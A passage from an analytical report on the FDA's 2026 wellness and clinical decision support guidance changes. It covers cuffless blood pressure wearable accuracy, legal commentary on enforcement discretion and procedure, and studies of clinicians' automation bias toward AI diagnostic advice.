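Gonzalez and Newberger thought the new policy was somewhat fairer. In their experience, smaller and more cautious companies that asked the FDA about a feature were told it was a device, while large technology companies already sold something similar. The new policy gives both groups the same written rule.

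### The case for letting people see the number

Supporters, including Oura's chief executive, distinguish awareness from diagnosis. Someone who notices that their blood pressure rises after sleeping badly can go to bed earlier without diagnosing anything. Karow compared the feature to bathroom scales, which shops sell without FDA oversight even though weight is closely associated with obesity.

The comparison with a scale is effective against the FDA's claim that some measurements are inherently diagnostic, but weaker against the argument about risk. A scale measures weight directly, and its owner can check it against another scale in a minute. A cuffless wearable infers blood pressure from other signals, using a model that the owner can't inspect.

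The wellness benefit is also uncertain. In its warning letter, the FDA quoted WHOOP's admission that the effect of blood pressure on sleep, recovery and performance has been little studied and is not well understood. The medical benefit could be larger. The journal article *Wearable devices in the management of hypertension* notes that wearables could detect masked hypertension, in which blood pressure is normal at the clinic but high elsewhere. They could also record readings over many nights, while a standard 24-hour test covers one, and might encourage people to keep taking their medicines.

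However, a company relying on the wellness policy may not sell its product for any of those purposes. FDA staff said at the town hall that products that sense body measurements also cannot make disease-related wellness claims under the policy, such as helping people live well with a chronic condition. The main health benefits would therefore come from people using the product in ways its maker cannot recommend.

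Karow asked what harm there was in someone with hypertension getting an idea of their blood pressure, since they would probably seek proper testing if they saw warning signs. This is reasonable when the wearable shows a warning sign, but the FDA's main concern in 2025 was about people whose wearable shows none.

### What a wrong reading can do

High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so a person with a falsely low reading may feel well and see no reason to doubt it. The FDA described a patient whose wristband wrongly shows normal readings at home but who has a high reading at the clinic. The doctor may attribute the high reading to "white coat" hypertension, a rise caused by the stress of the visit, and delay treatment. Over the years, untreated hypertension can lead to stroke, heart attack and kidney failure.

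Falsely high readings can cause worry and unnecessary appointments. The FDA's September communication also listed unnecessary medical interventions and inappropriate medication changes as possible consequences. Makary shared the concern about medication, and the January policy addresses it by prohibiting outputs that guide treatment. Labels may discourage some people from adjusting their medication, but they don't make the readings more accurate for those who adjust it anyway.

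These harms are plausible, but the size of the risk is unknown. The FDA did not report any injuries from WHOOP's feature in its letter or count injuries from other products in its safety communication.

Wellness readings may also reach clinicians. FDA staff said people can choose to share them. The Congressional Research Service noted a federal pilot, TEMPO, in which the FDA plans to let selected digital health devices operate under enforcement discretion while it collects data on their use. Those devices may use data from both regulated and unregulated wearables. Once a reading is in a patient's record, a clinician may struggle to tell which kind of product it came from.

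### How accurate are cuffless devices?

The usual benchmark is a standard that three bodies, including the European Society of Hypertension, published in 2018. *Optical methods for cuffless blood pressure measurements* sets out its main requirements. Researchers must test at least 85 people, taking three readings with the new device and four with a cuff and stethoscope. The average error must be no more than 5 mmHg (millimetres of mercury, the unit of blood pressure), and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the errors are spread, must be no more than 8 mmHg. A further test limits how much the average error varies from person to person.

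Published results for cuffless devices vary greatly. *Wearable Devices in Cardiovascular Care*, a 2026 review, cites Iqbal and colleagues' analysis of 23 validation studies. The average difference between the cuffless device and a reference monitor ranged from 0.3 to 7.8 mmHg for systolic pressure and from 0.2 to 8.6 mmHg for diastolic. The lowest of these averages are well within the 5 mmHg limit, but the highest exceed it. Averages alone can make a device look more accurate than it is, because readings that are 15 mmHg too high cancel out readings that are 15 mmHg too low.

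The studies are also hard to compare. *Wearable, cuffless, and portable devices for blood pressure monitoring (2015–2025)* covers 33 primary studies of cuffless devices. Some calibrated the device with a cuff, some with details such as age and weight, and others used no calibration or did not describe it. For reference measurements, the studies used devices ranging from a home monitor to a sensor inside an artery. *Advances in principles and technologies of non-mechanical blood pressure monitoring* reports that some studies met the error limits but tested fewer than 85 people or too few people with abnormal blood pressure.

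Calibration can make a cuffless device look more accurate than it is. Most of these devices start from a cuff reading and estimate how much blood pressure has changed since. If researchers test one soon afterwards, while the person sits still, blood pressure will have barely changed, and a device that just repeated the cuff reading would do well. *Top Things to Know* (Cohen and Brady, 2025), a summary of the American Heart Association's December 2025 statement on cuffless devices, reports that most validation takes place in roughly these conditions. In everyday use, movement, posture and the position of the sensor affect the result. Accuracy may also vary with skin tone, age and body shape.

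SGB Media describes calibration of WHOOP's blood pressure feature as a one-time step, whereas Cohen and Brady report that most cuffless devices need regular recalibration. WHOOP said that the FDA had not questioned the feature's accuracy. It also said it had trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and then checked the results against clinical readings. Those figures don't show how large the errors were or whether they grew in the months after setup.

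Wearables can be tested under more realistic conditions. In *Evaluation of Alysis-001 cuffless blood pressure estimation algorithm*, patients with hypertension wore a wrist device and an automatic cuff on the same arm for 25 hours. The cuff took a reading every 30 minutes, day and night. This kind of test can show whether a wearable follows changes in blood pressure during normal activity and sleep.

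Medical bodies remain cautious. Cohen and Brady described the accuracy and clinical usefulness of cuffless devices as uncertain and listed the gaps to fill before doctors adopt them, including evidence linking the readings to patients' health. *Wearable Devices in Cardiovascular Care* concluded that the published results fall short of what hypertension guidelines require before endorsing a device. No consumer product had completed full validation across groups such as pregnant women and older people. The review did conclude that wearables could be useful for following trends alongside conventional measurements. *Cuffless Blood Pressure Monitoring Devices* (Parati, Ochoa and colleagues, 2026), a European Society of Cardiology statement, calls the technology "a promising innovation in hypertension management".

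The American Heart Association advises clinicians to check a device's validation status even if the FDA has cleared it.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a person's true systolic pressure is 142 mmHg, well above 130, where hypertension begins under US guidelines. If the wearable's errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the chance of a reading below 130 depends on the average and standard deviation of those errors.

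If the average error is zero and the standard deviation is 8 mmHg, 130 is 1.5 standard deviations below the true value, and about 7% of readings fall below it. If the standard deviation is 12 mmHg, 130 is one standard deviation below the true value, and about 16% of readings fall below it. The table adds a device that reads 5 mmHg too low on average and a person whose true pressure is a healthy 118. All the figures are illustrative and do not describe any real product.

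| True systolic pressure | Average error | Standard deviation | Readings on the wrong side of 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 142 | none | 8 | 7% (falsely reassuring) |
| 142 | none | 12 | 16% (falsely reassuring) |
| 142 | 5 too low | 8 | 19% (falsely reassuring) |
| 118 | none | 8 | 7% (falsely alarming) |
| 118 | none | 12 | 16% (falsely alarming) |

The third row's average error and standard deviation equal the 2018 standard's limits. A device could meet those limits and still give this person a reassuring reading about one morning in five.

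Averaging daily readings helps if each morning's error is independent of the last. If the errors average zero with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg, the mean of a week's readings would almost never fall below 130. But poor calibration can shift every reading in the same direction. If the wearable always reads 15 too low for this person, their average will be about 127 no matter how many mornings they include. A smooth trend line could then make the wrong number more convincing.

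### What counts as validated?

The FDA's main safeguard is its condition that clinical-looking values be validated, which makers can meet with their own testing. When asked at the town hall what validation means, FDA staff said there were "no specific requirements". They encouraged companies to consult existing standards and publish their results, and said the agency might request a summary from those that did not. Hogan Lovells' *FDA Town Hall Sheds New Light on Updated General Wellness Policy* questioned how the FDA could obtain this information if the product is outside its authority.

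A company can choose how many people to test, how soon after calibration to test them and how much error to accept. The policy also allows products for children, although the American Heart Association says children may need their own validation methods.

No international standard yet exists for wearables that take occasional readings without a cuff, but a working group of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing one. The American Heart Association's experts expect it to test people who are awake in a laboratory, which would not show how well a device works during sleep, when WHOOP takes its measurements. Alpert, Sola and Friedman defended the laboratory approach in a February 2026 reply, *Letter to the Editor*, arguing that four decades of similar tests had brought tens of millions of useful monitors to market. Sola works for Aktiia, and Friedman disclosed a financial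 tie to it. The tests' record is persuasive for cuff monitors, which take a fresh measurement each time, but less so for a device whose accuracy depends on an old calibration.

The policy also makes it hard for companies to tell customers about good results. Covington noted that a maker must validate clinical-looking values but may not claim clinical accuracy. This weakens Makary's argument that the market should judge products. He told Fox Business, as Al-Faruque reported, that he wanted doctors to "choose from a competitive marketplace" when recommending products. Doctors can do that only by comparing error figures, which companies don't have to publish. Customers can easily judge comfort, battery life and price, so companies may compete on those instead.

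Gonzalez and Newberger found it confusing that a wearable's alert may suggest seeing a doctor but may not call the reading abnormal. The FDA later clarified that a clinical threshold can trigger an alert if the alert does not state the threshold or name a disease. Its sample message tells users that their resting heart rate "was high over the past few days" and that they should check with a doctor if this is unexpected. Colours and sounds must not suggest that a reading is abnormal, so the FDA has kept part of its objection to WHOOP's gauge.

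### Glucose

Early press coverage caused some confusion about the FDA's example of a glucose monitor with microneedles, which falls outside the wellness policy. On 7 January, Al-Faruque reported that "minimally invasive" glucose wearables would count as wellness products if people with diabetes or pre-diabetes were told not to use them.

The FDA does not appear to have changed the text after that report. The current document is still dated 6 January and records no correction, unlike the guidance on software for clinicians. Covington and Loeb & Loeb's *FDA Updates Its General Wellness Device Framework* (2026) both described the microneedle exclusion in January, and FDA staff repeated it almost word for word at the town hall. The most likely explanation is a misreading of the example, which first describes the monitor's wellness claim as valid and rules the product out as too risky only in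 its last sentence.

Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Broaden Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software Devices* presumed that a glucose sensor that does not pierce the skin could qualify, but noted that the FDA gives no example of one. In 2024, the FDA's *Do Not Use Smartwatches or Smart Rings to Measure Blood Glucose* warned consumers that the agency had not authorised any watch or ring to measure glucose on its own.

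The policy therefore treats the better-established technology more strictly. The FDA has cleared continuous glucose monitors that pierce the skin, including some for wellness use, but still requires review for them. A company with an optical sensor could avoid review by testing its own product and selling it only for wellness. The skin-piercing sensor carries more physical risk, but a wrong glucose reading can also be dangerous, especially for someone who uses it to choose an insulin dose.

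Software offers a third route. FDA staff said that an app giving wellness advice could qualify even if it uses readings from a separate glucose monitor. The monitor would remain a regulated device, but the FDA would not review the app's dietary advice. The Congressional Research Service noted that companies and consumers still don't always know when the wellness policy covers AI that analyses wearable data.

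## How far does the change reach, according to health lawyers?

Health lawyers broadly agree on which passages of its CDS guidance the FDA rewrote, but not on how much the changes matter. Covington concluded that the new text "does not represent a fundamental deregulatory shift". Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* called the updates incremental, and Honigman wrote that neither of the January documents was a wholesale revision. But Gonzalez and Newberger, writing on the FDA Law Blog, saw "a more expansive reading of the statute's CDS exemption", and Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) described the agency's January activity as a significant shift.

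### Changes in law and in practice

These lawyers are partly assessing different things. Covington asked whether the FDA had changed its interpretation of the law, and found that it mostly had not. The agency still holds that a specific diagnostic or treatment output fails the third of the four statutory criteria, and it still regulates software used for urgent decisions. Gonzalez and Newberger also considered what companies can now sell. They pointed to the wider definition of medical information, the lighter disclosure requests and the FDA's willingness to leave some risk scores unregulated.

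The text supports Covington on single recommendations, but Gonzalez and Newberger on medical information, where the FDA broadened its interpretation rather than just promising restraint.

Honigman noticed that the FDA had dropped two tools from its 2022 list of devices. One identified patients who might have an opioid addiction, and the other recommended a specific chemotherapy drug based on the patient's diagnosis and biopsy results. Honigman presumed that both now fall under enforcement discretion. But the FDA's current examples of non-device CDS include software that uses a diagnosis and biopsy results to tell a clinician that a patient belongs to the approved population for a particular chemotherapy drug. Recommending a drug differs little from reporting that the patient qualifies for it. The FDA may therefore read the exemption somewhat more broadly than its explanation of criterion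 3 suggests.

Cooley overstated the change in one respect, writing that clinical decision support (CDS) software that gives a single recommendation "can be considered non-device CDS". Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* correctly warned that the FDA did not say such software meets the third criterion for non-device CDS.

Sheppard Mullin argues that the shift is significant partly because of a third document, the 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software as a medical device, which the FDA withdrew on 7 January. The withdrawal may matter less than it appears, because the reissued CDS guidance still lists a document with that title among the agency's existing policies and links to the version published by an international forum of regulators.

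"Incremental" is a fair description of the legal change, but the practical change is large for companies whose tools draw one conclusion from ordinary patient records, because the FDA no longer intends to require a submission for those tools. Almost nothing has changed for companies that analyse scans or sell urgent alarms.

Most of these authors advise device companies, and an article that leaves many questions open gives readers a reason to hire a lawyer. Gonzalez and Newberger thought the FDA had sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they also asked whether it had now "prioritized innovation over patient safety", a concern their clients might not welcome. They wrote that risk scores and likely diagnoses could endanger patients if they haven't been properly validated.

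Academic lawyers have written little about the January text itself. The most prominent of them in the earlier dispute was Barbara Evans, whom Medtech Insight's *CDS Final Guidance Infringes On Free Speech, Professor Says* describes as a specialist in health law and the relationship between doctors and patients. Her 2023 petition objected to too much regulation, so it does little to balance the views of the industry's lawyers. Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard took the opposite view, that the FDA should oversee every AI tool used in care, but he too was speaking before the revision.

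### Who decides that only one option is appropriate?

The single-recommendation policy applies when "only one option is clinically appropriate". Polsinelli's lawyers noted in National Law Review that the FDA does not explain how it will judge this. In practice the maker decides first, because it can sell the product without submitting anything to the agency. The FDA would judge for itself only if something later drew its attention to the product.

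*The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, by Hardian Health, a consultancy that advises digital health companies, gives a narrow interpretation of the policy. According to Hardian, the FDA still expects software to list every appropriate option but accepts that some lists will contain only one. A tool that shows one treatment when two would be appropriate would therefore not benefit from the policy.

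The policy's wording supports Hardian Health's stricter reading, but a company could cite the FDA's examples in support of a looser one. The tool that plans treatment for cognitive impairment takes the patient's preferences into account, which would hardly matter if only one plan were medically acceptable. The antibiotic tool names one drug, although doctors can often choose among several. The FDA presents both as cases in which only one recommendation is appropriate, so it may be using "appropriate" to mean the option that best fits the patient, even if others are defensible.

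In the FDA's example, diagnostic software may leave out "highly improbable" alternatives, so its maker must choose the probability below which it drops a diagnosis. Suppose the software gives a patient with chest pain a 96% chance of a muscle strain and a 4% chance of a blood clot in the lung. The doctor would see the possible clot with a 1% cut-off but not with a 5% cut-off. The FDA names no cut-off and does not say whether it should be lower for more dangerous conditions.

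### Does moving urgency to another criterion matter?

In January the FDA moved its discussion of urgency from criterion 3, on recommendations, to criterion 4, on independent review. Arnold & Porter took this to mean that the FDA no longer automatically excludes software for time-critical decisions. Hardian Health called that kind of reading wrong. The text supports Hardian Health, because the FDA states that software for such decisions does not meet criterion 4.

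Covington saw the move of urgency to criterion 4 as a technical answer to critics who had complained that time is not part of criterion 3. Gonzalez and Newberger thought it changed nothing in practice, because urgent software was already a device. That is true compared with 2022, but the move affects how the new policy works. The FDA now overlooks one kind of failure under criterion 3, giving only a single output, if the software meets the other criteria. If urgency still belonged only to criterion 3, the maker of a sepsis alarm could argue that its product failed nothing else and deserved the same leniency. The maker can't argue that now, because urgency is also a failure under criterion 4.

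The new position might help a developer who tries to prove that clinicians have time to check a particular tool's advice. The FDA excludes urgent software because a clinician is "unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the advice, but in the same section it accepts alternative approaches that make review possible, and it mentions usability testing. The FDA's flat statement about time-sensitive decisions would still make this a difficult case to win.

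Cooley objected to the policy itself. It argued that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aerospace paper from 2004.

### What does "time-critical" mean?

The FDA does not define the term. Cooley described the regulated category as recommendations that require an immediate response, "e.g., within 24 hours". In the FDA's example, however, the 24 hours refers to how soon the software predicts that a heart attack or similar event may happen. The two periods can differ, because a tool that predicts a stroke within the next month might still call for treatment today.

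The examples are the best available guide to how far the change reaches. The products in the last three rows can qualify as non-device CDS if they also give clinicians enough information to review the advice.

| What the software does | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Predicts hospitalisation for heart failure from daily readings, such as those from a wearable | Time-critical, so it regulates the software |
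| Estimates the likelihood of poisoning by digoxin, a heart drug, and indicates an antidote | Time-critical, so it regulates the software |
| Checks hourly oxygen and heart rate readings for signs of deterioration | Time-critical, so it regulates the software |
| Warns of low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin | Can be non-device CDS |
| Suggests several intravenous fluids from a hospital patient's daily blood tests | Can be non-device CDS |
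| Supplies standard sets of orders for admission to critical care | Can be non-device CDS |

A tool for critical care can qualify, so the setting alone does not decide whether a tool does. The two digoxin examples suggest that the FDA asks whether the patient may already be in danger. The heart failure example fits this explanation poorly. It gives no time window, and neither does the FDA's example of a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events, which the agency has chosen not to regulate. The heart failure tool uses daily readings, but the FDA does not treat them as a forbidden pattern under criterion 1. The FDA states no principle that explains why only one of these two predictions is urgent.

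### How much must a maker disclose?

Gonzalez and Newberger expected the FDA to accept less detailed labelling, which would help companies with complex or proprietary algorithms. Greenberg Traurig agreed that developers may have more flexibility in how specifically they describe their algorithms. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA’s 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) instead emphasized that the FDA now expects "clear, accessible documentation". Covington noted that the agency had kept its 2022 list of recommended disclosures but placed much more stress on usability.

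All four descriptions are compatible with the text, because the FDA relaxed one part of the list. A maker may now summarise its general approach, and a description of the algorithm's logic is only one way to do so. The rest of the list remains demanding. The FDA still recommends that the maker:

- identify the intended users and patients, and the information the software needs;
- describe the data behind the software, so that clinicians can judge whether those data represent their own patients;
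- report the results of validation studies, including groups of patients for whom performance is untested or variable;
- show what is unknown about the individual patient, such as missing test results.

The FDA asks for adequate background on the software's sources even if the software is proprietary. One of its examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The maker tells clinicians the size of the dataset and summarises the results, but does not adequately disclose which details from the patient's record the software uses, whether the validation data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. The FDA would therefore regulate this software as a device.

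The last of those omissions could be the hardest to correct. A maker can publish its validation results once, but it must explain the main influences on each recommendation for each patient. Covington also noted that the FDA does not address software based on new kinds of data or emerging evidence, which by definition lack the "well-understood and accepted sources" that the agency wants.

### The missing comment period

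*Good guidance practices* (2019), in the Code of Federal Regulations, divides FDA guidance into two levels. Level 1 includes first interpretations of a law, policy changes "of more than a minor nature", and complex scientific or highly controversial issues. The FDA must normally publish a draft of Level 1 guidance, invite comments and review them before it issues a final version. Level 2 covers existing practices and minor changes, and the agency can put it into effect as soon as it posts it online.

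The FDA treated the CDS revision as Level 2, according to a note at the end of the reissued guidance, but the note does not separate the main changes of 6 January from the correction of 29 January. In *Regulatory must reads*, an analysis from the testing company Eurofins, Stowe described both January updates as Level 2 and saw a notable change in how the FDA's device centre makes policy.

Arnold & Porter thought Makary's public statements and the size of the changes pointed to Level 1. It also acknowledged another interpretation, that the choice of procedure shows the changes were not major. FDA staff similarly called the wellness document a clarification.

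The argument for Level 1 is stronger. A revision can be more than minor without being close to a fundamental shift. The FDA stopped enforcing device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation, and it reversed the stance on blood pressure wearables that it had taken against WHOOP six months earlier. Controversy alone also puts a subject in Level 1, and McCarty described the pushback against the 2022 guidance as record-setting.

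The FDA could have skipped the draft stage even under Level 1. The rules allow this if public participation beforehand is "not feasible or appropriate". In FDA's *Report and Plan on Best Practices for Guidance* (2024), the agency gave three circumstances in which it expects to use this exception:

- public health reasons call for immediate action;
- a law, executive order or court order requires it;
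- the new policy is less burdensome and consistent with public health.

The third seems to fit the January changes, but Arnold & Porter found no indication that the FDA had decided to use the exception. To use it, the FDA would have had to announce the guidance in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and take the position that public participation beforehand was not feasible or appropriate.

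Gonzalez and Newberger called the lack of consultation unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's own account supports them, since it reported in 2024 that it had issued only a "small proportion" of Level 1 guidance without prior comment. It publishes no comparable figure for substantial changes made through Level 2, so it is hard to tell how rare this case is. When the agency suggested using both routes more widely, commenters asked it to keep exceptions rare. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported that the drug industry's main trade group was among the objectors. The FDA replied that it valued public participation and would generally seek comments on Level 1 drafts first. In *FDA Encountering Strong Opposition to CDS Final Guidance* (2023), Medmarc assumed that any new version of the CDS guidance would start as a draft, with 60 to 90 days for comments.

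Opponents of the stricter 2022 guidance, including Senator Cassidy, also complained about procedure. Medtech Insight's *Petition Argues FDA's CDS Software Guidance Violates The Law* reports that the Clinical Decision Support Coalition's lawyer argued the agency had violated procedural law. The FDA had published a draft of the 2022 guidance in 2019 but published none for the looser 2026 version, so anyone who found the earlier process inadequate has more reason to object to this one.

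Arnold & Porter said opponents might challenge the documents under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. Remedies short of a lawsuit are weak. Anyone may comment on guidance at any time, but the FDA might not act on comments until it next revises the document. Anyone who believes the agency broke its guidance rules can complain to the responsible official's supervisor and eventually to an ombudsman. The FDA took a more open approach in August, inviting feedback on a discussion paper about generative AI devices before settling its policy (FDA, 2026).

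### Why enforcement discretion is weaker than exclusion

A company that relies on enforcement discretion knows what the FDA currently intends but has no legal right to hold the agency to it. Danzis and Dworkin described enforcement discretion as "policy rather than law". Individual FDA employees may depart from guidance only with a good reason and a supervisor's agreement, which offers some protection against an erratic decision but none against new leadership that rewrites the guidance. If that happened, a single-recommendation tool could face enforcement even though neither the tool nor the law had changed. The FDA has not promised a transition period.

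Software that Congress has excluded from the definition of a device is better protected than software covered only by enforcement discretion, because the FDA must issue a formal order to bring it back under regulation. But the FDA can decide without an order that a product never met the four criteria for exclusion, and it can change how it interprets them. Honigman noted that the FDA's narrower interpretation in 2022 left makers of risk scores unsure whether products they had sold as unregulated were devices. Those companies could argue in court that the FDA had misread the law. A company relying only on discretion could not, unless it also claimed that software giving a single recommendation meets the statutory criteria.

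The lack of a comment period makes the policy even less durable. The FDA loosened it immediately by calling the change minor, and a later commissioner may try to tighten it the same way. Stowe warned that under this approach expectations can shift "with minimal notice", a risk that start-ups often cannot absorb.

Software that offers a list of options can be fully exempt, while the FDA merely chooses not to enforce its requirements against software that names one option. A cautious developer may therefore still prefer to show a second option. This preserves some of the incentive the FDA wanted to remove.

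The FDA's promise also covers only its own enforcement of federal device law. It does not stop injured patients from suing or states from applying their own laws. Arnold & Porter expected liability for malfunctions and misread results to remain a key issue whether or not a product needs FDA review.

### The lawyers' advice to companies

Health lawyers differ less in their advice than in their interpretations of the change. The law firm Katten, in National Law Review's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* (2026), offers the rule of thumb that software should rely on ordinary clinical information, offer "options rather than commands" and make its reasoning clear to the clinician. This design is close to the one the FDA already accepted in 2022, and it remains the safest.

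According to Hardian Health, the main task for companies that want to give a single recommendation is to justify that no other option is appropriate. The FDA doesn't ask them to submit this justification, but a company that has recorded which clinical guidelines it followed, and why its software drops the alternatives, will be better placed if the agency or a court later asks.

The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory warned in *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a bulletin on JD Supra, that claims suggesting time-critical use, or reliance on unvalidated data, can bring even lower-risk software under FDA oversight. A sales page that promises faster decisions in emergencies could therefore bring a product under oversight despite careful design.

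Cooley advised developers to reassess their existing software, since some functions that used to need review may no longer need it. Danzis and Dworkin told companies to watch how the FDA applies the policies. Honigman advised repeating the legal analysis whenever the product or its marketing claims change. An update that adds a new data source, such as heart monitor signals, could turn an exempt tool into a regulated device.

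## Will clinicians catch a wrong recommendation?

If software avoids FDA review, the clinician becomes the main check on its recommendations. Makary wanted the agency to trust clinicians with that job. Advice to make the software's reasoning clear to them helps patients only if they read the reasoning and notice when it is wrong. Experiments suggest that clinicians catch some wrong recommendations but also abandon many of their own correct answers when software disagrees.

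### The FDA's account of automation bias

The FDA describes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. In an error of commission, the clinician follows incorrect advice, for example by prescribing the wrong drug because the program recommended it. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because nothing prompted them, for example by overlooking a dangerous drug combination that triggered no alert.

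The FDA believes urgency increases automation bias because the user has too little time to consider other information, so it still regulates tools such as sepsis alarms. It also considers how automated a product is, but does not explain how much automation is too much.

For less urgent software, the FDA relies on disclosure and on clinicians having time to review recommendations. But the law's fourth criterion is whether the maker intends the software to enable independent review, not whether clinicians carry it out. The FDA says developers may need usability testing "in some cases", and it does not ask for evidence that users notice wrong recommendations. Software could therefore meet the criterion even if most of its users never opened the explanation.

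*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, partly supports the FDA's view of urgency. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. They changed a correct judgement to an incorrect one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not change this rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Automation bias also occurred when the experts were not rushed, so regulating only the urgent tools would not remove it.

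### What clinicians objected to

Sumant Ranji, a hospital doctor who directs a centre for diagnostic excellence at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), thought the January changes would allow much wider use of generative AI in diagnosis. In *Analyzing This Week's Federal Healthcare AI Announcements*, he warned that this could increase automation bias. He also feared deskilling, the loss of ability through lack of practice, if a new generation of clinicians came to depend on software for routine tasks. He was also concerned that AI might lead doctors to order too many tests and to diagnose conditions that would never have caused harm.

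Ranji doubted that the FDA had kept software for urgent decisions under regulation as consistently as it claimed. The FDA's examples of software that can avoid regulation include tools that recommend antibiotics or intravenous fluids. He pointed out that these decisions "can certainly be urgent" in hospital.

The FDA could answer that it judges software by its intended use. Its fluids example uses daily blood tests and offers several options, which suggests routine care. But its antibiotic example does not specify how ill the patient may be. A doctor treating suspected sepsis needs to choose an antibiotic quickly and might consult a tool whose maker intended it for less urgent infections. The FDA would regulate the alarm that detected the sepsis but might not regulate the software that recommended the antibiotic.

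Arthur Lazarus, an adjunct professor of psychiatry at Temple University, doubted that a "glass box", meaning software whose logic the user can inspect, would keep patients safe. In *FDA loosens AI oversight*, published on KevinMD, a website for doctors' commentary, Lazarus (2026) argued that busy doctors may not click through layers of explanation when an answer looks reasonable and their employer rewards speed. He called this "a predictable human response to overload", not a failure of professionalism. He also made the case for the change, arguing that medicine often has a best answer, that software should be free to give it, and that a competent assistant could save overburdened clinicians time.

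Henry Bair and Mak Djulbegovic, resident physicians at Wills Eye Hospital in Philadelphia, made a similar argument in *Easing AI and Wearables Regulation Is a Risky Move* (2026), published in the medical news outlet MedPage Today. They accepted that some deregulation was reasonable, since step counters do not need the scrutiny that diagnostic tests do. They objected more strongly to the single-recommendation policy. They called a lone recommendation "a directive dressed up as advice" and thought that generative AI's fluency would make its mistakes harder to spot. They also expected patients to bring wellness readings to their appointments, where the readings would influence treatment regardless of the label.

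Bair and Djulbegovic wanted the FDA to keep enforcement discretion but make it "a structured fast lane, not a dark lane". Companies that skipped review would still publish what their tool does, what data they tested it on and what it should not be used for, and would report on its performance after sale. Developers would keep most of the speed they want, and hospitals would have information to check before they buy.

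All three commentaries appeared within about two weeks of the announcement, so their claims about how clinicians would behave were predictions. Experiments partly test those predictions.

### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

The most direct test is a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results for 44 doctors, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary reference sources. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

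Reviewers scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Scores averaged 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The statistically adjusted gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). The doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some of the others may never have seen the errors.

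Many of the doctors were misled even though they had been trained to question AI and did not have to use it. But the trial had no group that worked without AI, so the 14-point gap combines two effects: flawed advice led some doctors away from answers they would have reached alone, and it deprived others of useful help. The results do not show how much each effect contributed.

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues measured how the same radiologists read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) with right and wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly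 when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

These experiments measure how clinicians respond to wrong advice, not how often it harms patients. The researchers made the advice wrong in half the cases for one group in Pakistan, and in 12 of the last 40 mammograms. A good product would err much less often. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the model made its own errors instead of ones planted by researchers. In 0.6% of observations, pathologists became less accurate after seeing the model's output, and only 0.2% met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting wrong advice. The developers were reporting on their own model, but the low figure is plausible for an accurate tool.

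Most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks instead of live consultations, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. That could bias the results in either direction. A doctor with a real patient can ask another question or order a test, which may expose a mistake. But a full waiting room may leave the doctor less time to think than a volunteer in a study has.

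Warnings can help. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious planted errors in three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light colour and an accuracy rating generated by three other language models. Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, but the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small.

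The improvement suggests that clinicians need to know when to doubt a recommendation, as well as how the software generally works. The FDA's recommended disclosures do not include a second system's rating of each recommendation. A company that added such a rating would have to make sure that the second system did not make the same mistakes as the first.

### Is one recommendation more persuasive than a list?

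The FDA required a list of recommendations in 2022, partly because it thought a single recommendation would sway clinicians more. Bair and Djulbegovic still think so, but in the closest available test, a list swayed clinicians more.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, recruited 101 radiologists in the United States. Each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or more scans. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. They used GPT-4's real mistakes rather than planting any. The ranges in the last column reflect whether the explanation given with the wrong diagnosis was correct.

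| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working without AI | How often their answer matched a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not statistically significant) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification | 65% for the top diagnosis | 2.5 points (not statistically significant) | 63–80% for the top diagnosis |
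| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

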